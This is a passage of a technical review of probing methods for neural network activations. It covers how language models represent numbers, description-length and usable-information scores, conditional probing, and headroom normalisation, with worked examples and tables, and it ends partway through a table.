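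The wide range of numbers makes a high R² easy to achieve. Nearly all the variance in the logarithms comes from differences in the number of digits, so a predictor given only the digit count would have an R² of about 0.99. Yet its predictions would be within 1% of the true value only about 1% of the time. Getting half the predictions that close would require an R² of about 0.99999, assuming normally distributed errors.

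Length is only part of the explanation. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers with as many digits as the real ones. These probes had larger squared errors than the probes for the real numbers, so the activations carry information about value beyond length.

**Digits.** Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead placed each digit on a circle. In base $b$, the digit $t$ has the coordinates

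$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right).$$

For each digit, a separate linear probe predicted these coordinates, and the angle of the predicted point determined the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. In base 10, average accuracy from the third layer onwards was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. When they treated the whole number as one digit in base 2,000, accuracy was below 1%.

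That last comparison tests the whole value more strictly than the digits. With ten positions on the circle, a probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit, but with 2,000 positions it can be off by only 0.09 degrees. So the failure in base 2,000 doesn't show that the activations lack approximate magnitude. Comparing base 10 with other small bases is fairer. Accuracy in those bases was typically no higher than 20%, although it was relatively high in base 5.

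Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with several circles to form a helix. They predicted the activations from a number $a$, rather than the number from the activations, using nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the sine and cosine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, tracks the last digit. Lee and colleagues list this structure as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature as a straight direction.

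The helix's score is neither a correlation nor a recovery rate. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, on one problem and then replaced the activations at its number with the helix's prediction for a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's raw score (its logit) for the different number's answer, and compared the helix with other replacements. These are the results for the best layer:

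| Replacement | Addition | Division by 5, rounded down | Multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in the number | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activations, and nearly all of that comes from the circles. A polynomial, which varies smoothly with the size of the number, does much worse on addition but ties with the helix on division by 5. Principal components beat the helix on both division and multiplication, so the activations contain useful structure that the helix misses. The case for periodic structure therefore depends on the task, even with a causal score.

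### Why a correlation of 0.99 rarely gives the exact integer

Suppose the integers from 0 to 999 are equally common. Their standard deviation is 288.7. If a well-calibrated value probe has a correlation of 0.99 with the true number, the standard deviation of its errors is

$$288.7 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 41 .$$

A prediction rounds to the right integer only if it is within 0.5 of it. If the errors are normally distributed, about 1% of predictions are that close. The probe would get the hundreds digit right about two-thirds of the time but do little better than chance on the tens digit. It would need a correlation of about 0.999997 to get the exact integer half the time.

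We can compare it with a digit probe that predicts each of the three digits correctly 97% of the time and otherwise outputs a random wrong digit.

| | Value probe | Digit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true number | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| R² | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| RMSE | 41 | 75 |
| Exact integer | 1% | 91% |

The value probe scores better on correlation, R² and squared error, but the digit probe is exactly right about 90 times as often. The digit probe's mistakes are rare, but it scores worse on all three metrics because an error in the hundreds digit can be very large.

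High correlation and exact recovery also rule out different interpretations. If the activations contained only a circle for each digit, a linear probe could predict the number's value with a correlation of 0.80, because a weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates roughly follows the digit. So a correlation of 0.80 would not be evidence of a separate number line, though 0.99 would be evidence of something beyond those circles. Linear probes could not reliably recover the last digit from a number line alone, so Levy and Geva's high accuracy is evidence that the activations contain more than a number line, but not that they lack one.

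### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared several accounts of how models represent numbers by testing whether probes could recover the exact integer. They trained the probes on the input embeddings (the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer) of integers from 0 to 999, and tested them on integers left out of training. Two regression probes predicted the number, one directly and one through its logarithm, and their answers were rounded to the nearest integer. Two other probes, one using binary digits and the other using sine and cosine waves, scored all 1,000 integers and chose the best match. The wave-based probe was nearly perfect on most models and consistently beat the others.

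Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that this result contradicts the claim of a linear encoding. It does show that the embeddings identify numbers precisely, which Zhu and colleagues had left in doubt. But low exact accuracy doesn't rule out a linear signal for magnitude, since even a value probe with a correlation of 0.99 would score about 1% on this test.

The one exception, OLMo 2 32B, shows that a low score on an exact test doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the information being tested. The wave-based probe did poorly on this model, but the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so it evidently handles numbers precisely in some form that the probe doesn't fit.

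*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to numbers in ordinary sentences and to every layer of six models. Wave-based probes recovered unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy in most cases.

Magnitude does better when the score is a correlation. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) ranked the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and compared this ranking with the one each hypothesis predicts. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for distances between logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for distances between the numbers themselves. Magnitude on a log scale also explained 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits.

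Cacioli argues that the disagreement between earlier studies is methodological, and the contrast between these scores supports him. But his experiment is a weak test of the digit account because it looks at how many digits a number has, not which ones. In his set, 15 is the only number above 10 that doesn't end in zero, so a representation of the last digit would have had little chance to show up. He also presents Zhu and colleagues as favouring a linear scale over a logarithmic one, although their probes predicted logarithms.

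A periodic signal in the activations doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover digits, either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text. They measured how strongly the number embeddings varied with a period of 10, and how well a linear probe could identify the last digit. The LSTM had the stronger periodic signal, but its probe performed at chance, while the transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

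The strength of the wave depends on how far apart the average embeddings for different last digits are. A probe also needs the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit to be close together in the directions that separate those averages, but in the LSTM they were widely scattered. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can't beat chance without some periodic signal, but that even an arbitrarily strong signal isn't enough.

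### When exactness is a fair demand

An explanation of exact arithmetic should recover exact numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 98.0% of pairs of numbers below 100, which it could not do using approximate magnitudes alone. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Noise in a single stored value would more often produce answers that were off by 1 or 2.

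Exact recovery is a poor test of a claim about approximate magnitude. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, examines whether models preserve the order of numbers and how they compress large ones. If a network stored every number with a typical error of 10%, rounding would recover the number 3 about 90% of the time and the number 900 less than 1% of the time, so the score would depend mostly on which numbers the researchers chose. A tolerance proportional to the number, like the 1% margin that Zhu and colleagues used, is more suitable, though 1% is still strict for a rough sense of size.

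If the magnitude account is right, numbers should also be harder to compare when they are closer together, which can be tested without decoding anything. The evidence is mixed. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in one digit, and closeness made little difference: the model was wrong on 6% of pairs when the units differed, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. But when Cacioli asked the instruction-tuned version to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", accuracy rose from 75.2% to 89.2% as the ratio between the quantities rose from 1.05 to 3. The model may rely on digits when the prompt contains them and on rough magnitude when it doesn't.

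Interventions raise the same scoring problem. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations along the direction found by their probe and counted any larger answer as a success, which happened up to 73% of the time. Levy and Geva adapted this linear intervention to aim for a particular number in Llama 3 8B, and it produced that number less than 1% of the time. Their own intervention changed one digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. On the same exact-match test, it gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and it came close in about half. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also store numbers in other ways.

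## Description length and usable information

Accuracy, correlation and exact recovery all score a trained probe, so two layers can get the same score even if the probe needed a hundred labelled examples on one and a million on the other. Zhang and Bowman exposed this kind of difference by reducing the probe's training data. Description length includes it in the score by adding the bits needed to learn the probe to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Usable information measures how well the best probe of a stated kind can do, regardless of how many examples it needs.

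### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations for $n$ words. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, she can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. The total over all the labels is the cross-entropy loss that researchers minimise when they train a classifier.

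Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so Alice's message has to convey that too. In the online code, she never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training method, and divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block with a uniform code, which spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each label when there are $K$ classes. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and word $j$ has activations $x_j$ and label $y_j$, the total length is

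$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

Suppose there are four classes and 800 labels, and compare two representations, A and B:

| Block | Labels | A, bits per label | A, total bits | B, bits per label | B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform code) | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.6 | 160 |
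| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | 800 | | 540 | | 720 |

By the last block, the probes on A and B are equally good, so their final loss doesn't distinguish the two representations. The description length for B is 180 bits greater because its probe needed more examples to reach that loss.

In the variational code, Alice does send the weights. She and Bob first agree on a broad distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights. Training then produces a narrower distribution $\beta$, and the length is

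$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)}\right].$$

The KL term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, and it gives the number of bits Alice needs to send the weights. A weight takes few bits if its exact value hardly affects the predictions, because Alice can send it imprecisely. The other term is the average number of bits she needs to send the labels.

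### Real and random labels in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains the fixed word vectors, and the code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real tags | Online code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
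| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the code for the random labels was 75% longer. The probe can memorise the random labels, but only one word at a time. The variational code gave a similar result. Its training method also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. It left 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random labels.

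Comparisons based on code length were also more stable than those based on accuracy. In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random labels than for the real tags, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random starting point, while code length consistently ranked layer 1 ahead. On the same figures, selectivity is higher for layer 2 (7.9) than for layer 1 (5.6).

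Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the word vectors but had random weights in the other layers. The online code was shorter for the trained network on all seven tasks. For part-of-speech tags in layer 1, the code took 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one, while the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%. They take such results as evidence that code length separates the networks better than accuracy does. But the accuracies look close only because both are near 100%. The trained network makes about half as many errors, a larger proportional difference than its 35% saving in bits.

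The two codes mostly agree, with a few exceptions. On layer 2, when the task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), although the trained network had higher accuracy and a shorter online code. For named entities and relations between words, layer 1 scored best on the variational code, while layer 2 scored slightly better on accuracy and the online code. The variational code gives only an upper bound on the description length, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) explains, so a longer code may mean a looser bound rather than less accessible information.

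Code length doesn't always identify the better language model either. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, an older model that produces word vectors from context. Versions whose loss on their own training task ranged from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable code lengths when probed for phrase types. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) still chose the method to study how language models encode gender, on the grounds that ordinary probes can classify representations of random data about as well as real ones.

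### Compression with no help from the activations

Researchers often divide the length of a uniform code by the length of the probe's code and call the result compression. For a single target and dataset, compression gives the same ranking as code length, just as R² gives the same ranking as squared error. *Theory as data compression* (2026) proves the same for a score that rescales code length using a baseline and an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty. These rankings can differ when the comparison is between competing targets.

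Suppose one target is a yes-or-no label that is "no" 95% of the time, and its rival is a label split evenly between "yes" and "no". Someone who knows only how common each class is can send a label in an average of

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

bits, where $p_k$ is the frequency of class $k$. This is the label's entropy. If the activations carry no information about the uneven label but a good deal about the even one, the scores might be:

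| | 95/5 label | 50/50 label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, bits per label | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label entropy | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Probe's code, bits per label | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Compression against the uniform code | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of label entropy removed | 0% | 50% |

The uneven label ranks first by compression, even though its probe ignores the activations. Comparing code length with label entropy reverses the ranking and gives the null predictor a score of about zero on any target.

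*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression against a uniform code to compare how well models encode different features of speech sounds, each with three possible values. A feature that takes the same value for most sounds would score well whatever the network had learned. The same problem affects *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which examines a forecasting model. According to that paper, the code for a control task should be at least about as long as the uniform code, but this is a fair test only if the control labels are evenly spread.

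Ordinary datasets are less skewed than 95/5, but they still show the effect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports the entropy of part-of-speech tags in 11 languages. Based on its figures, tag frequencies alone would compress the tags by a factor of 1.11 in English and 1.39 in Telugu.

### Why mutual information can't favour a representation

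Pimentel and colleagues also made a more basic objection to probing. They argued that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which the activations $R$ reduce uncertainty about a target $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ left for an ideal observer who can do any calculation on the activations. By the data-processing inequality, processing an input can never increase its mutual information with a target. The activations are calculated from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They almost certainly don't contain less, because two different sentences will practically never produce the same activations, so an ideal observer could work out the sentence from them. Mutual information is then equal for the sentence and the activations, whatever the network has learned.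 An untrained network gets the same score if it keeps all sentences distinct.

The loss of any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe, however complex, to get the best estimate. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

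Their own experiments show that the assumption of unlimited calculation doesn't fit real probes well. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as its fastText vector, because an ideal observer could identify the word from the activations and look up the vector. Yet the estimated gain from using BERT was negative in six of the 11 languages, including Turkish, where it was −0.13 bits. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The estimates therefore partly measured how easily a probe could extract the information, and the researchers called on the field to define ease of extraction properly.

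The percentage gain also depends on what the gain is divided by. Pimentel and colleagues stress that BERT gave at most 12% more information than fastText, even in labelling grammatical relations. The 12% comes from English, where the gain was 0.55 bits and the label entropy was 4.48 bits. But fastText left only 1.00 bits of uncertainty, so BERT removed 55% of what remained.

### Control tasks and information gain

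Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns. The expected loss of a probe $q$ can be written as

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the ideal ones, $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned to use them well. For probes on the same activations and target, only the last term varies.

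Zhu and Rudzicz compared two ways of choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives the probe random labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' information gain replaces the activations with less informative ones. Both measure the difference between the probe's results on the real task and on the control. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that if both methods use cross-entropy loss, their errors as estimates of information have nearly the same form, a difference between two KL terms plus constants.

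Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment supports this equivalence much less than they suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by information gain in cross-entropy. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low mean the rankings are almost unrelated. None of the three pairs of criteria they tested is the one their derivation covers, which uses cross-entropy for both. The near-equivalence is therefore supported by the algebra, not by the experiment, and switching from cross-entropy to accuracy can change which probe wins even when the control stays the same.

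### Information that a stated kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer the data-processing argument by limiting the observer. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but only the plain text is of any use to a reader without the key. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss within that family:

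$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is the reduction in this loss when the predictor is allowed to see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The family must always include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information can't be negative.

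Processing can increase usable information. Suppose two activations hold independent random bits, and the target is whether the bits differ. Their mutual information with the target is 1 bit, but the best a linear probe can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer has an activation that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, the usable information rises to 1 bit. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

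Any claim about usable information depends on the chosen family of probes. If the family includes all functions, usable information equals mutual information and the tie returns. If it includes only linear probes, the result covers only linearly accessible information, so usable information about the black and white discs in OthelloGPT would be much lower for linear probes than for nonlinear ones.

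Usable information also depends on the best predictor in the family, no matter how many examples a probe would need to find it. Representations A and B in the worked example would have equal usable information if their losses stayed equal as more data arrived, even though B's description length is longer.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) presents the common scale of bits, which allows many comparisons, as a key strength of usable information. However, the highest possible score is the entropy of the target, so it varies between targets. A perfect probe for the 95/5 label would score only 0.29 bits, while a probe that removed a quarter of the uncertainty in four equally common classes would score 0.5. Choosing between rival targets therefore requires dividing by label entropy here too.

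### R² as usable information

R² comes from the same definition if the predictors output Gaussian distributions. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain every Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean that is a linear function of the activations. If the predicted mean is $p$ and the true value is $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{(y-p)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. On average, the loss of the best linear probe is its MSE divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Without the activations, the best choice is to predict the target's mean every time. The MSE is then the target's variance, and the constant is the same. Subtracting one from the other gives

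$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = \frac{s_{\text{target}}^2 - \text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{R^2\, s_{\text{target}}^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 1/2, which makes usable information equal to R² times the target's variance. For a target with several coordinates, usable information is pooled R² times the total variance.

Usable information therefore depends again on the target's variance, which R² removes from squared error. In the earlier example of two targets that swap ranks, the usable information is 0.02 nats for target A (variance 0.04, R² 0.5) and 0.9 nats for target B (variance 1, R² 0.9). Measuring A in units a tenth as large raises its usable information to 2 nats, which is more than B's.

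Letting the family choose the Gaussian's variance as well solves this problem. The lowest average loss is then $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \cdot \text{MSE})$, and usable information becomes

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{s_{\text{target}}^2}{\text{MSE}} = -\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 - R^2).$$

This measure no longer depends on units and always ranks targets in the same order as R², but it spreads out R² scores near 1. Raising R² from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 1.66 bits, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

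### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Researchers often probe a layer and a baseline, such as the network's word vectors, and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that this penalises a layer for losing information the baseline already provides. Suppose the word vectors leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and a deeper layer leaves 0.5 bits because it has lost some information about the word itself. Subtraction gives the layer a score of −0.1 bits. But if the layer also has new information from the context, a probe that sees both might leave only 0.1 bits, so the layer adds 0.3 bits to what the word vectors provide.

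Conditional probing measures this addition. It trains one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the layer, to estimate how much usable information the layer adds:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R, B).$$

Pimentel and colleagues instead trained separate probes on BERT and fastText, which is one reason their gains could be negative. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a similar baseline, but takes it from a chosen part of the input and adds an upper limit.

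Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the question that Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's second layer scores lower on parts of speech only because words are harder to recognise there. They used linear probes and measured the results in bits:

| Target | Separate probes, layer 1 | Separate probes, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
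| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For parts of speech, at least half of the first layer's lead disappears, which means that much of it did come from word identity. But the first layer stays slightly ahead, whereas selectivity had put the second layer well ahead. For grammatical relations, most of the lead remains.

The change was larger in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word vectors. Separate probes suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Under conditional probing, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors don't supply remained accessible much deeper in the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend across layers.

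### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Description length depends on how fast a probe learns, so it also depends on the number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song et al., 2020) plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. The final loss is the height of this curve at the size of the dataset, and the online code length is roughly the area under the curve up to that point. If the curves for two representations cross, the ranking of the representations by either score can change as the dataset grows.

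This happened when they compared three representations of handwritten digits:

| Score | Labels | Network trained on photographs | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length | 60 | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Final loss | 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length | 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |

The autoencoder has the lowest loss with 60 labels and the highest with 31,936. Its code is still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels on the large dataset, because the total code length includes its lower losses from when there were few labels.

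The ranking of ELMo's layers also changes as the dataset grows. For part-of-speech tags, the word vectors have the shortest code with 461 labels (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2) but the longest with 474,838 labels (92,403, against 52,649 and 65,469). The stability that Voita and Titov found across probe designs therefore doesn't extend to dataset size.

Whitney and colleagues use an artificial example to show why neither dataset size is right. Each input is a list of $d$ random bits, and the label is 1 if a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label with some values flipped at random, and the other is the raw list of bits. The noisy label lets a probe predict well at once, but more examples don't improve its predictions, while the raw bits are useless until the probe has seen enough examples to solve for the secret subset.

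With 100 bits and a 10% chance of a flip, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode given the noisy label. Given the raw bits, the entire dataset takes 100 bits, however large it gets, because Alice sends 1 bit for each of 100 independent clues and nothing after that. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code for datasets of up to about 213 labels, and the raw bits do for larger ones.

Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing the loss that counts as success instead of the number of labels. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss, surplus description length is

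$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(L(i) - \varepsilon,\ 0\right).$$

Once the probe reaches the target loss, more data no longer changes the score. Until then, the method gives only a lower bound. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scores on the large ELMo dataset are 2,765 for layer 1, 7,070 for layer 2 and more than 40,883 for the word vectors. On the small dataset, all three scores are lower bounds, so they don't yet support a ranking of the layers.

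The choice of tolerance can still decide the winner. In the example with the secret subset, the noisy label wins at a tolerance of 0.5 bits, which it meets almost immediately, but the raw bits win at 0.1 bits, which the noisy label can never meet.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's test loss, multiplied by the number of training labels, from the description length, so they don't have to choose a tolerance. They designed this score to study whether fine-tuning brings out abilities a language model already has or teaches it new ones, but the calculation also works for probes. If the final probes for A and B in the worked example each have a loss of 0.4 bits per label on new data, their excess description lengths are $540 - 320 = 220$ and $720 - 320 = 400$ bits.

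A low excess isn't necessarily good. Donoway and colleagues show that the excess is near zero for random labels, because the model learns nothing that would help with new examples. It would be near zero for the same reason if the activations contained nothing about the target, so ranking representations also requires the final loss. But the excess is large when random labels are tied to words, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because a probe can learn them.

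### Bayesian evidence

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) scores a representation by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a probe gives to all the labels, averaged over the weights it could have before training. A very simple probe gets low evidence if none of its possible weights fit the labels. A very flexible probe can also get low evidence, because it spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels.

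Evidence is closely related to the online code. By the rules of probability,

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x_{1:n}),$$

so the negative logarithm of the evidence is the length of an online code with one label per block. The predictions come from averaging over all the probe's weights, with more weight on settings that fit the earlier labels. It follows that evidence can also rank representations differently as the dataset grows.

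The main difference in practice is that Immer and colleagues choose the probe separately for each representation, taking whichever linear or nonlinear probe and strength of penalty gives the highest evidence. On tasks involving single words or pairs of words, the best probe for trained representations was usually nonlinear. But they also found that linear probes on BERT could overfit without a strong enough penalty.

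This changed how BERT compared with fastText's fixed word vectors. Across six languages, fastText had higher evidence for tense, while BERT had higher evidence for grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText had higher evidence on all the single-word tasks. The researchers suggest this is because Turkish builds words from many meaningful parts, and fastText builds its vectors from parts of words. BERT had higher evidence in all six languages for labelling grammatical relations, which depends more on context.

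Immer and colleagues also report that random representations did not beat trained ones on any of their 28 tasks. But their random representations were new random numbers for every example, which carry no information, so they were easier to beat than an untrained network would have been.

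## Floors and ceilings set by the input

Conditional probing measures how much a layer adds to a baseline, but not how much it could have added. A gain of 0.3 in R² is nearly all of the possible gain if the full input beats the baseline by 0.33, but less than half if the full input beats it by 0.8. *How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, October 2026) places each probe score between two reference points, one from a simple part of the network's input and one from all of it.

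### The share of headroom

Let $T$ be the target, $O$ a simple part of the input that the researcher chooses in advance, and $I$ the whole input. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from $O$, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from $I$:

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

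Here $\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that the target still has for someone who knows $O$. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

No probe can score above the exact ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the input, but a probe can score below the floor, because the network may not preserve $O$ in its activations. A score at or below the floor doesn't by itself show that the activations contain information beyond $O$.

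$U$ equals R² when the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1. If the ceiling is 1 and the floor is above 0, $U$ equals one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of the best predictor from $O$. This is a skill score like the ones forecasters use, with a stricter reference than the null predictor.

When the headroom is close to zero, a probe score can't provide evidence of anything beyond $O$, whatever the network has learned. Suppose the target depends on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$, which the network has to infer from the rest of the input, $X$. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish in two ways:

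- The target hardly depends on $Z$, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. If changing $Z$ by 1 changes the target by at most $L(O)$, the headroom is at most $\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\text{Var}(Z \mid O)]/\text{Var}(T)$.
- $X$ reveals little about $Z$, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. If $Z$ can change the target by at most $M$ in total, the headroom is at most $M^2\, I(X;Z \mid O)/(2\,\text{Var}(T))$, where $I(X;Z \mid O)$ is the mutual information, in nats, between $X$ and $Z$ for someone who already knows $O$.

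### A falling score with an unchanged share

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Garg trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses of 32 studies. For each study, the network received the reported effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, the part of its uncertainty that comes from limited data. The true effects also varied between studies, with variance $\tau^2$, which the network did not receive. The best weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so a network that weights studies well should have some estimate of $\tau^2$.

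The main target was the logarithm of the total weight, $\log \sum_i 1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$. The floor used only the sampling variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the ceiling also used the reported effects, whose scatter helps estimate $\tau^2$. Because the data were simulated from known formulas, Garg could calculate both exactly.

Garg then shifted the data so that the typical (median) contribution of sampling variance to a study's total variance rose from 31% to 71%. These are the results for the largest network:

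| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
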